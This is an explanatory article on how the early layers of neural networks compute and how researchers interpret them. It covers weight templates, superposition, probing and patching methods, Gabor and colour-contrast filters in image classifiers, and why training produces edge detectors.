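# What the early layers of neural networks compute and how they can be interpreted

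## How a network reads its input, and why researchers start there

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring how wrong the outputs are and shifting each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. After enough repetitions, the network may label photographs or continue sentences very well, but the people who trained it have little idea how it does so. Interpretability researchers try to find out. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata et al., 2021) compares this work to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program, with the weights as the machine instructions.

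Each layer of a network takes a list of numbers, does a fairly simple computation on it and passes a new list to the next layer. Only the first layer works on the input itself (the pixels of a photograph, the squares of a game board, the words of a sentence), so only its weights apply directly to things a person can identify.

### One layer, with numbers

A standard layer computes

$$h = f(Wx + b)$$

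where $x$ is the input as a list of numbers, $W$ is a matrix of weights, $b$ is a list of constants (the biases) and $f$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. A common choice for $f$ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The list $h$ has one entry for each unit, or neuron, of the layer. For unit $i$ alone the formula is

$$h_i = f\Big(\sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j + b_i\Big).$$

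Row $i$ of $W$ therefore has one weight for each coordinate of the input. If the input is a 3-by-3 image, the row has nine weights, which one can arrange in the same grid and lay over the image as a template. Brightness at a pixel raises the unit's value if the weight there is positive, lowers it if the weight is negative, and has no effect if the weight is zero.

Suppose black is 0 and white is 1, and a unit has a ReLU, a bias of −1, and weights of −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. These weights form a template for a vertical edge that is dark on the left and bright on the right.

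| Image | Each row, or rows from the top | Weighted sum | After the bias | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching edge | 0, 1, 1 in every row | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Same edge, low contrast | 0.3, 0.7, 0.7 in every row | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Uniform white | 1, 1, 1 in every row | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Horizontal edge | 0, 0, 0, then two rows of 1, 1, 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Edge the wrong way round | 1, 1, 0 in every row | −3 | −4 | 0 |

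The bias sets a threshold that faint edges barely exceed. The ReLU outputs zero both when there is no edge and when the edge is the wrong way round, so a network that needs to detect edges of both kinds needs a second unit with the signs of its weights reversed.

There is an exact sense in which the row is a picture of what the unit responds to. Among all inputs of the same overall size (the same sum of squares), the weighted sum is largest for the one proportional to the row itself. (Real pixels cannot go below zero, so no photograph matches a template with negative entries perfectly.)

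### What the coordinates stand for

Each pixel in a colour photograph has three numbers, for red, green and blue. Image classifiers usually begin with a convolutional layer, which applies the same small templates at every position in the image. Voss and colleagues point out that the first-layer weights connect directly to the colour channels, so researchers can print each template as a tiny colour image, and many have done so. The striped edge detectors that typically appear there are called Gabor filters. A network that plays a board game receives one or more numbers per square, and its templates can be drawn on a diagram of the board.

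Words must be converted into numbers before a network can process them. The simplest way is to use a one-hot vector, which is a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at the entry for the current word and 0 everywhere else. The same method works for language models, whose vocabularies consist of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Multiplying $W$ by a one-hot vector picks out one column of $W$, so the weight $W_{ij}$ is the amount that token $j$ adds to unit $i$. Each row of $W$ therefore gives a ranking of the vocabulary, from the tokens that raise the unit most to those that lower it most, rather than a picture as it does for image inputs.

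In most modern language models, a learned matrix $E$ first turns each one-hot vector into an embedding, a shorter list of numbers that stands for the token, and the units work on that embedding. For Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Anthropic researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Its input has 5,120 one-hot coordinates, one for each of 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions in the text, and the network compresses them into vectors of 256 numbers. A weight attached to one of those 256 numbers no longer corresponds to a particular word.

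A second-layer unit has one weight for each first-layer unit, and a weight of 0.8 from unit 17 can't be interpreted until somebody has worked out what unit 17 responds to. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a 2020 conference talk by Olah, describes first-layer weights as "contextualized automatically", whereas the other layers require understanding the neurons first.

Researchers can approximate how a second-layer unit responds to the original input by multiplying the second weight matrix by the first, ignoring the nonlinearity between them, and reading the product as a template. Voss and colleagues do this often, but they also show that it can hide an input's effect. The smallest case has a single input $x$ and two first-layer units, ReLU($x$) and ReLU($-x$). A second-layer unit that adds the two computes the absolute value of $x$, yet the product of the weights is $1 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot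 (-1) = 0$, as if the input had no effect. The same thing happens in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Some of its units respond to an object's boundary whichever side has the fine texture, and the two cases cancel in the multiplied weights.

### Reasons for starting at the first layer

Researchers start with the first layer mainly because its input coordinates are known. The other reasons follow from the layer's position. A first layer often has only a few dozen or a few hundred units, so one person can look at all of them. About a thousand of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units are in its first five layers.

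Circuits in the early layers are also short. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them. A feature is a property of the input that a unit or a combination of units responds to. In a fully connected network with 100 units per layer, there are 100 routes from a pixel to a unit in the second layer, and $100^9$, or a billion billion, to a unit in the tenth.

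Researchers also start with the early layers because explanations of later layers depend on them. Olah and colleagues explain the curve detectors of InceptionV1 by their connections to simpler curve and line detectors in the previous layer. If the labels on those simpler detectors were wrong, the account of the curve detectors would be wrong too, however carefully someone had read the weights between them. In his talk, Olah said the group understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 units (30%) "quite well", with about 80% coverage in the early layers. No outside standard exists for "quite well", but the difference is large enough that the early layers were probably easier for this group to read.

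Something similar holds in at least one language model. In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) studied a version of BERT, an older twelve-layer model, that had been fine-tuned to judge film reviews. In 500 reviews, they replaced single tokens with their nearest neighbours in the embedding space and measured how far the model's internal vectors moved. The vectors moved more with depth, except at the last layer. They also took the vector at the position of "ashamed" in one review and found the vocabulary entries closest to it at each layer. "Ashamed" ranked first through the ninth layer. By the twelfth, it had dropped out of the top five, which included "2005", "courses" and "productive".

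Conti and colleagues take this as support for using the first layers as stand-ins when explaining a model, but that goes further than the evidence. A vector that still resembles its input token is easier to interpret, but the resemblance does not show that the model's output depends on the information found there. The results also come from only one model and one task.

### When a weight differs from the pattern it detects

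Neuroscientists ran into a flaw in the template reading when they trained classifiers on brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) shows that a sensor can have a large weight even if it doesn't pick up the signal of interest.

Suppose one sensor records a signal $s$ plus a disturbance $d$, such as a heartbeat, so $x_1 = s + d$, and a second sensor records only the disturbance, so $x_2 = d$. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract, $x_1 - x_2 = s$, which means weights of 1 and −1. The second sensor contains none of the signal, and its weight is there to cancel the disturbance. Reading the weights as a template for the signal would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that the signal appears in both sensors with opposite signs.

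For a linear unit there is a correction. If $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs (how strongly each varies, and how strongly each pair varies together), the pattern that belongs to a weight vector $w$ is

$$a \propto \Sigma_x w.$$

Let $s$ and $d$ be independent, with variances of 1 and 9. Then $x_1$ has variance 10, $x_2$ has variance 9, and their covariance is 9. The pattern is $(10 - 9, 9 - 9) = (1, 0)$, which correctly places the signal in the first sensor alone.

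The coordinate that looks useless on its own can even get the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ only in their average on $x_1$, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier gives $x_2$ twice the weight of $x_1$. The correlation between the class and the classifier's output is 0.92, compared with 0.83 for $x_1$ alone and 0.04 for $x_2$ alone. The formula again turns the weights (1, 2) into a pattern of (1, 0).

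Weights and patterns match when the input coordinates are uncorrelated and, strictly, have equal variance. Photographs are far from meeting this condition because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Even the −1 column in the edge template both responds to darkness on the left and subtracts the brightness shared by the whole patch. The weights still correctly describe what the unit computes, but a large weight at a coordinate does not imply that the thing the unit detects is present there.

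### Superposition

The template reading also works best when each unit responds to one feature, but many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two connected units each respond to five features, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between features.

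One explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in small networks that had to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

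If five features are represented as directions in a plane, arranged as a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. A feature that is active at strength 1 therefore also registers at 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and at −0.81 on the two far corners. A ReLU removes the negative readings and a small negative bias removes the 0.31s, so only the active feature still registers. But if two features on either side of a third are active together, the third registers at 0.62 even though it is inactive. This interference is tolerable only when features are rare enough to seldom coincide. The tradeoff improves enormously in spaces with many dimensions, because $n$ dimensions have room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with $n$.

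Elhage and colleagues were unsure how far their results from toy models would carry over to real networks. Still, early layers may not be free of superposition. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, cites experiments by Gurnee and others in which the early layers of language models tended to hold many features in superposition, while middle layers had some units dedicated to a single high-level feature.

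Networks can also mix features when they have enough units to keep them separate. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden units on a logical formula made of eight pairs of variables, which is true if both variables in at least one pair are true. One unit per pair would have been enough, but training produced a network that mixed the pairs. One unit, for example, responded to four of them. They guess that mixed solutions vastly outnumber unmixed ones, which would make training more likely to land on a mixed one.

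Yet the formula was still there to read in the first-layer weights. Adler and colleagues ignored the signs of the weights and, for each input's column, looked for the other column that correlated with it most. Given enough training data for the network itself to do well, this almost always recovered every pair. The rows made poor templates, but the columns, taken across all the units together, gave the answer. (It helped that the researchers knew what sort of formula to look for.)

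### Embeddings without meaningful coordinates

Learned embeddings pose a more basic problem, because their individual coordinates need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that if we multiply every embedding $x$ by an invertible matrix $M$, and replace the weights $W$ that act on it with $WM^{-1}$, the network's output stays the same because $(WM^{-1})(Mx) = Wx$, even though the embedding's coordinates have changed. Directions in the space can still carry meaning, such as the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman".

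Multiplying the weights by the embedding matrix solves this problem. The product $WE$ again has one column per token, so the tokens can be ranked again. Adler and colleagues tested the idea on their logical formulas by placing a fixed scrambling matrix in front of the network, which made the first-layer weights look random. One unit had its two largest weights in columns 2 and 15, which were unrelated to its function. After multiplication by the scrambling matrix, the familiar pairs reappeared and showed that the unit handled the pairs (2, 12) and (0, 9).

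Weights expressed in terms of tokens can still be misleading. In the tiny transformer from the Transformer Circuits Thread, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token, though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The researchers attribute it to interference from the compression into 256 numbers. They found it by measuring how removing the weight changed the model's error, not just by looking at the weight's size.

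### The methods and what each can show

All the examples so far rely on reading weights, which gives the direct effect of each input on each unit, for every input at once and without running the network. This method doesn't show which inputs occur in practice or whether later layers use the result. Voss and colleagues add that researchers usually look only at the largest weights, and that nobody knows how much the many small ones matter.

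Another approach is to find the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. Researchers either search a dataset for them or use feature visualization, which adjusts an artificial input step by step until the unit's output peaks. Dataset examples show how the unit behaves on real data, but not which part of an image it responds to. If the top examples are photographs of dogs, the unit could be detecting dog heads, snouts or fur. Feature visualization narrows this down further because everything in the artificial image is there to raise the unit's output. Neither technique rules out a second, rarer kind of input that also activates the unit.

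A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a layer's activity to predict some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, counts probes among the most widely used tools in the field. A successful probe shows that the information is present but, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns, not that the network uses it. Most probes are also linear classifiers, so their weights can be misread in the same way as those in the two-sensor example.

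Ablation means removing a component, often by setting its output to zero, and measuring what the network loses. Olah said in a talk that when his group removed a detector for heads and necks facing right, the network misclassified animals that faced right. Such a loss shows that the network depended on the component, but not what the component computed. Finding no loss is even weaker evidence, because another component may have taken over.

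Activation patching copies a component's activity from one run of the network into another. In an example from *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), researchers patched one module at a time in a transformer that classifies sounds, starting with the first block and then moving to each later one, and checked whether the score for "vacuum cleaner" rose enough to change the answer. This tests the causal effect of the patched component, but it can miss effects that depend on two components at once. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) quantify this limitation in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*. If a cubic polynomial describes how two components affect the output, three of its ten terms involve both components, and patching one at a time misses all three. With five components, it misses 40 of 56 terms, or 71.4%.

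Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to undo superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activity vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one feature, but a good reconstruction does not prove that the features are real. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that, on artificial data with known features, three of four designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. On activity from real language models, simplified versions with frozen components matched the fully trained ones on the standard tests, including tests of how interpretable the features looked.

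## Edge and colour detectors in the first layer of image classifiers

Classifiers trained on photographs tend to have very similar first layers, whatever they are meant to recognise. Some of the filters are small striped patches that respond to edges, and most of the others respond to changes of colour. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, remark that people who find anything else suspect badly chosen settings or a software bug.

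### Convolution

A fully connected first layer needs a separate weight from every pixel to every unit. A convolutional layer has a small set of templates, called filters or kernels, and applies each one at many positions in the image. The output of filter $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$h_k[i,j] = f\Big(\sum_{c}\sum_{u,v} W_k[c,u,v]\; x[c,\,i+u,\,j+v] + b_k\Big),$$

where $c$ runs over the three colour channels, and $u$ and $v$ run over the rows and columns of the filter. This is the same weighted sum as before, computed on one patch of the image at a time.

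ResNet-34, a widely used classifier with 34 layers, has 64 filters in its first layer. Each filter covers 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, so it has 147 weights. The filters move two pixels at a time (the stride), which gives 112 by 112 outputs per filter on an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The whole layer has 9,408 weights because each filter uses the same weights at every position. A fully connected layer with the same inputs and outputs would have about 121 billion. Sharing the weights also means that an edge detector learned from one corner of the image works everywhere else.

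Engineers used convolution with hand-designed kernels long before they trained the kernels. The Sobel kernel, for example, has the rows (−1, 0, 1), (−2, 0, 2) and (−1, 0, 1), and measures how much brighter the right side of a patch is than the left. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) uses it to show what a useful filter does, and adds that trained first-layer filters often look similar.

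### Gabor filters

The standard mathematical description of the striped filters is the Gabor function. Morita and Okuno (2026), in *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs*, write it as

$$G(x,y) = A\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi}{\lambda}(x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta) - \varphi\Big).$$

The cosine produces parallel stripes, and the exponential is a round window that fades away from the centre. Multiplying them leaves a small patch of stripes. The parameters do the following:

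- $A$ sets the overall strength.
- $\sigma$ sets the size of the window.
- $\lambda$ is the distance from one bright stripe to the next.
- $\theta$ is the direction in which the stripes alternate. At 0 they stand upright, and at 90 degrees they lie flat.
- $\varphi$, the phase, slides the stripes along under the window. At 0 a bright stripe sits in the centre, which suits a thin bright line. At 90 degrees the centre falls on the border between a dark stripe and a bright one, which suits an edge.

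Some Gabor filters have a window stretched along the stripes. *Do Generalized-Gamma Scale Mixtures of Normals Fit Large Image Datasets?* (2025) uses a bank of 42 Gabor filters, some with proportions taken from measurements of the visual cortex.

To see what such a filter does with an edge, take $A = 1$, $\sigma = 2$, $\lambda = 4$, $\theta = 0$ and a phase of 90 degrees. The seven weights along the middle row are then

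$$0.32,\quad 0,\quad -0.88,\quad 0,\quad 0.88,\quad 0,\quad -0.32.$$

The other rows repeat this pattern more faintly, so one row is enough for a vertical edge. With dark pixels at 0, bright pixels at 1 and no bias, the results are:

| Pixels in the row | Weighted sum | After the ReLU | Same filter with signs reversed, after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge in the centre: 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 |
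| Edge two pixels to the right: 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Edge two pixels to the left: 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | −0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Edge in the centre, bright side on the left: 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.56 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Uniform white | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A shift of two pixels makes the response negative, because the bright side of the edge no longer covers the filter's bright stripe. Convolution helps only if another copy of the filter is in the right place. With a stride of 2, the next copy is centred on the shifted edge and outputs 0.56. With a stride of 4, the edge falls halfway between two copies, two pixels from the centre of each, so both output zero. The filter with reversed signs outputs 0.32 at both positions and detects the edge.

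### Colour-contrast detectors

A colour-contrast detector compares colours across a patch. Suppose the weights for red, green and blue are (−0.5, −0.5, 1) on the left half of a filter and (0.5, 0.5, −1) on the right half. A blue pixel on the left, (0, 0, 1), adds 1. A yellow pixel on the right, (1, 1, 0), also adds 1, so a change from blue to yellow produces a strong response. A uniformly blue patch gives zero, because each blue pixel on the left adds 1 and each one on the right subtracts 1. An edge between black and white also gives zero, because the three weights at each pixel sum to zero and so any black, white or grey pixel contributes 0.

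Vision scientists call a cell opponent if some stimuli raise its activity above a baseline and others of the same kind lower it below that baseline. The blue–yellow filter is opponent in colour, and the Gabor filter is opponent in space. Trained filters often combine colour and spatial opponency. *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (Harris, Mihai and Hare, 2020) cites ZFNet, an early classifier whose first layer combines edge and colour information.

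### From visual cortex to AlexNet

Neuroscientists knew about filters like these decades before anyone trained a large classifier. In 1962 Hubel and Wiesel described simple cells in the visual cortex, which each respond to a bar or edge at a particular angle in a particular part of the visual field. *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026) traces the development from such findings to Fukushima's layered model of the visual cortex in 1980, and then to the trainable convolutional networks of LeCun and colleagues in 1989.

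In 1996 Olshausen and Field showed that a learning procedure could by itself produce filters resembling those of simple cells in the visual cortex. They looked for a set of image patterns from which any patch of a natural photograph could be rebuilt using only a few patterns at a time. In 2012 AlexNet, a network built by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, won the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Its first layer contained Gabor-like filters and blobs of colour, although its builders had trained it only to name the object in each photograph.

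### Messy filters and pairs of opposite sign in InceptionV1

In 2020, Olah's group catalogued the early layers of InceptionV1 and found that most first-layer units were either Gabor filters or colour-contrast detectors, as in every other vision model they had looked at. InceptionV1's versions were messier than usual. The group thought this was probably because the training signal had reached the first layer only weakly, but they had no way of knowing. During training, a network passes its error backwards from the output, layer by layer. InceptionV1 predates two techniques that make this work much better in deep networks: batch normalization, which rescales the activity inside the network, and the Adam optimizer, which adapts the step size for each weight.

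They also noticed that the Gabor filters almost always come in pairs, with one filter the negative of the other. The worked example shows why this is useful to a network with ReLUs. (The second layer goes on to combine such pairs into units that respond to an edge whichever side is dark.)

Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, had already measured the pairing of opposite filters in AlexNet. They scaled every filter to length 1 and found the filter in the same layer with the lowest cosine similarity to it, where −1 means exact opposites and 0 means unrelated filters. In the first layer, these similarities were clearly negative, while those for random filters were only just below zero. The effect faded gradually in deeper layers.

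Shang and colleagues attributed these pairs of opposite filters to the ReLU and tested the idea by replacing it. Their replacement outputs two numbers for each filter, $\max(z, 0)$ and $\max(-z, 0)$, where $z$ is the weighted sum. It therefore keeps negative responses, which makes a second filter with opposite signs redundant. The pairs disappeared in networks trained this way, which is much better evidence than a correlation because the researchers had removed the supposed cause. Accuracy also improved when they made the replacement only in the first layer of a VGG-style network, another common design, and halved the number of filters there. The error rate fell from 6.90% to 6.45% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and from 30.27% to 28.43% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes.

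### Why training produces edge detectors

There are several explanations for the edge detectors themselves. They are partly compatible, and they account for different properties of the filters.

Neighbouring pixels in an image tend to be similar, except at the sharp borders between objects. *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022), by Ingrosso and Goldt, tests whether these borders affect the filters a network learns. They trained fully connected networks, which have no built-in preference for small patches, on artificial images with sharp edges. Many units developed localised filters, whose large weights were all in one small region. As a control, they trained the same network on a Gaussian version of the images, which has correlations between pairs of pixels but looks blurry. The network performed only slightly worse on this version but learned very different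 filters.

Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, worked out how this happens in the simplest case, a single ReLU unit that learns to tell inputs with long-range correlations from inputs with short-range ones. Early in training, its weights $w$ approximately follow

$$\frac{2}{\tau}\frac{dw}{dt} = \phi\!\left(\frac{\Sigma_1 w}{\sqrt{\langle \Sigma_1 w, w\rangle}}\right) - (\Sigma_0+\Sigma_1)\,w,$$

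where $\Sigma_0$ and $\Sigma_1$ are the covariance matrices of the two classes, $\tau$ sets the speed of learning and $\phi$ acts on each entry separately. The second term keeps the weights from growing too large. The first decides their shape. If $\phi$ rises faster than a straight line, weights in a region that is already slightly ahead grow faster than the rest, and the unit ends up with a single bump. Otherwise the weights spread out into a wave across the whole input.

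The shape of $\phi$ depends on the distribution of individual pixel values, particularly its excess kurtosis. Excess kurtosis is zero for a bell curve, positive when extreme values are more common than in a bell curve, and negative when they are less common. Pixels that are always −1 or +1 have the lowest possible value, −2. Lufkin and colleagues predicted localised filters when the excess kurtosis is sufficiently negative, and the results of simulations from 30 random starting points per setting matched this prediction. For inputs whose pixels are all −1 or +1, the equation also predicted exactly where the bump would form in 26 of 28 runs.

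These results all come from artificial data, and the filters have no orientation. Image statistics can therefore explain why a filter becomes limited to a small region, but this model doesn't explain why it becomes a stripe at a particular angle.

**Sparse coding.** Olshausen and Field's procedure does produce oriented filters. A common form of it chooses patterns $g_i$ and amounts $a_i$ to minimise

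$$\Big\|x - \sum_i a_i g_i\Big\|^2 + \beta \sum_i |a_i|,$$

where $x$ is an image patch. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the patch, and the second, weighted by $\beta$, penalises using many patterns at once. Gabor-like patterns suit this goal because a small region of a photograph usually contains few prominent edges, so most of the $a_i$ can be close to zero. Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for patterns whose amounts are statistically independent, gives similar filters, as Bell and Sejnowski showed in 1997.

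Sparse coding shows that edge detectors are an efficient way to describe photographs, but AlexNet and its successors have no sparsity penalty in their training objective. They could still arrive at a sparse code without one, but a result from Lufkin and colleagues suggests that they may learn edge detectors for a reason other than efficiency. ICA found localised filters on data with an excess kurtosis of 7.66, for which their theory predicts that a network's filters will stay spread out.

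**The training task.** A classifier has to pick out whatever helps it tell the classes apart. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, propose an equation for this:

$$W^\top W \;\propto\; \sum_{\text{images}}\;\sum_{\text{patches } p} (\nabla_p F)(\nabla_p F)^\top.$$

Each row of $W$ is a filter, $F$ is the network's output, and $\nabla_p F$ lists how much the output changes when each pixel in patch $p$ gets slightly brighter. If the output depends only on the difference between two neighbouring pixels, the gradient is proportional to (1, −1), and the equation implies that the filters will give those two pixels weights of opposite sign, which makes them simple edge detectors.

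Beaglehole and colleagues compared the two sides of the equation in AlexNet and VGG13 and found correlations above 0.9 in every convolutional layer. The correlations were lower before training. Their proof covers only a single training step from weights of zero. The equation relates two properties of the same trained network, so by itself it doesn't explain why the output should depend on edges. It also doesn't determine the individual filters, because rotating the set of filters, $W \to QW$ with $Q^\top Q = I$, changes every filter but leaves $W^\top W$ unchanged.

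Their second experiment is more convincing. They took a kernel machine, a classifier that compares images with one another and has no filters to train, and started with a matrix that weighted all pixels in a patch equally. They then alternated between fitting the classifier to photographs of house numbers and replacing the matrix with the right-hand side of the equation. This produced a set of edge detectors, which also picked out edges in ImageNet photographs. So labelled images and this one rule can produce edge detectors without a neural network. The particular labels seem to matter little, since Yosinski and colleagues note that networks trained without any labels learn the same kinds of filter.

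In the visual system, cells with a round centre and an opposing surround come first, in the eye, and cells tuned to oriented edges come later, in the cortex. Most image classifiers skip the first stage, but Lindsey and colleagues found in 2019 that a convolutional network develops centre-surround filters if one of its early layers is very narrow. Harris and colleagues followed this up with 2,490 networks whose second layer had between 1 and 32 filters. They measured each unit's responses to striped gratings and plain colours, and checked whether these went both above and below its response to a black image.

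In the networks trained on CIFAR-10, almost all units in a very narrow second layer were opponent in both space and colour, and most units in the next layer were opponent in neither. Wider networks did not show this split between layers. Untrained networks had no opponent units at all, so the opponency was learned. On ImageNet the pattern appeared only partially and only in the narrowest networks, but those networks reached just 5% to 20% accuracy, which makes them a poor test. A narrow layer seems to affect which detectors form and where, but it can't be the reason edge detectors exist, because they also appear in networks without one.

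### How inputs and labels change the filters

Harris and colleagues also shuffled the red, green and blue channels of the photographs at random from image to image. Most colour-opponent units disappeared, but the spatially opponent ones remained. When they instead rotated every hue by 90 degrees, a group of units that had preferred orange-red came to prefer green, a shift of exactly 90 degrees. Most other units still preferred hues at the extremes of the red, green and blue channels. The preference for orange-red must therefore have come from the photographs, while the more common preferences also reflect how computers store colour.

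Labels can also have an effect. An event camera records only changes in brightness, so its output consists largely of moving edges. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) used a network that other researchers had trained on event-camera recordings of ImageNet as a teacher for ResNet-34 students. The students were given ordinary colour photographs and learned to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher assigned to the matching recordings. One student learned from the teacher alone, and another learned from both the teacher and the true labels, with nominal weights of 20% and 80%.

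| Model | Correlation between colour channels | Correlation between adjacent pixels | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.549 | 0.391 | 73.9% |
| Mixture | 0.544 | 0.398 | 69.7% |
| Teacher alone | 0.747 | 0.575 | 53.5% |

Higher values of the two correlations mean that a first-layer filter treats red, green and blue more alike and that its weights vary more smoothly. The student taught by the event model alone had smooth filters of three kinds: single-colour gradients, colour-opponent filters and Gabor-like edge detectors. The mixture student's values barely changed.

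The student that learned from the edge-only teacher alone had cleaner edge detectors, but it also trained on less heavily distorted images than the others, so the teacher may not be the cause. Kihara and colleagues argue that the milder distortion could not have smoothed the filters, but they report no first-layer figures for a student that learned in the same way from an ordinary colour model, which would have settled the question. The mixture student's behaviour changed considerably with almost no change in these first-layer statistics. On images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, it classified by shape 37.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for ordinary training.

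A vision transformer instead cuts the image into squares, often 16 by 16 pixels, and multiplies the 768 numbers in each square by a learned matrix called the patch projection. This is a convolution whose stride equals the width of the filter, with no nonlinearity after it. If an edge moves by two pixels, no copy of the filter is centred on its new position, so later layers must account for the shift. Individual filters may also have little meaning on their own, for the same reason that individual coordinates of a word embedding may not. Dosovitskiy and colleagues, who introduced the design in 2020, showed the principal components of the filters, which are the patterns that account for most of the variation among them. These look like smooth gradients and stripes.

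The same approach works on inputs that aren't images. A sound recording is a list of air-pressure readings, and a filter on it is a short waveform. *Phase Harmonic Correlations and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) notes that first-layer filters for audio, like those for images, usually respond to a limited band of frequencies. A Gabor filter in one dimension is a brief burst of a pure tone, and its wavelength sets the pitch. At 16,000 readings per second, a wavelength of 40 readings matches a tone of 400 hertz. For DNA, each of the four letters becomes a one-hot vector, so a filter is a table of scores with one column per position. If the filter gives 1 point each for T, A, T and A in that order and 0 for everything else, the sequence TATA scores 4 and TACA scores 3. With a bias of −3, the filter responds only to the exact match. Biologists use similar tables to describe motifs, the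 short sequences that particular proteins bind to, and trained first-layer filters often resemble known motifs.

### Do the filters transfer?

If first-layer filters are general, a network should be able to use another network's filters without losing accuracy. Yosinski and colleagues tested this by randomly splitting the 1,000 ImageNet classes into two halves and training an eight-layer network on each. They copied the first layers of one network, froze them, and trained new upper layers on the other half of the classes. With one or two copied layers, accuracy was almost the same as the 62.5% achieved by a network trained entirely on the new classes. It dropped slightly with three copied layers and more with four to seven.

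Some of that later drop came from separating neighbouring layers that had adapted to each other, rather than from the change of classes. When Yosinski and colleagues froze the lower layers and retrained the upper ones on the same classes, accuracy still fell if they split the network in the middle, because retraining did not restore those adaptations. Accuracy did not fall in this way when they split it after the first or second layer.

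In 2009, Jarrett and colleagues found that random filters worked almost as well as learned ones in small networks. This suggested that any filters might work in the first layer if the rest of the network could adapt to them. In Yosinski's larger network, however, accuracy fell quickly with one or two layers of random filters and was close to chance with three.

Filters can transfer well without being identical. *Convergent Learning* (2015) matches up the units of separately trained networks by how closely their activity correlates. The first layer agreed best on average, but the correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3, so some filters had no real counterpart in the other network. The students in the event-camera experiments give a similar picture. Kihara and colleagues took each first-layer filter in one model, found the most similar filter in another, and got average cosine similarities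 of 0.53 to 0.58, however the models had been taught. (Random filters of that size would score about 0.2.)

More recent work replaces learned filters with a handful of simple formulas. Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, start from eight typical filters, found by grouping those in ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network with many layers in which each filter works on a single channel. Formulas that blur the input and then take differences between neighbouring positions match the eight filters well. A reduced version of ConvNeXt limited to these eight fixed filters was almost as accurate on ImageNet as one that learned its own. The result covers filters throughout the network, so it suggests that this kind of generality may extend well beyond the first layer. However, the network still learned how to combine the channels, which leaves it a great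 deal of freedom.

### What fixed Gabor filters gain and cost

If training so reliably finds Gabor filters, an engineer could supply them directly. Morita and Okuno tried this on a small problem with scarce training data. They took 8,400 greyscale photographs of ten objects on a turntable from four distances, then trained networks on images from one distance and tested them on the other three. Some networks received the plain images, and others received the output of fixed Gabor filters at four orientations, split into positive and negative parts so that neither was lost. The table gives test accuracy averaged over the four training distances.

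| Input to the network | ResNet18 | MobileNetV2 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain image | 92.06% | 87.37% | 61.92% |
| Gabor filters, one phase | 88.24% | 86.43% | 66.04% |
| Gabor filters, two phases | 91.08% | 87.57% | 66.33% |
| Gabor filters, two phases and two sizes | 94.39% | 88.85% | 68.59% |

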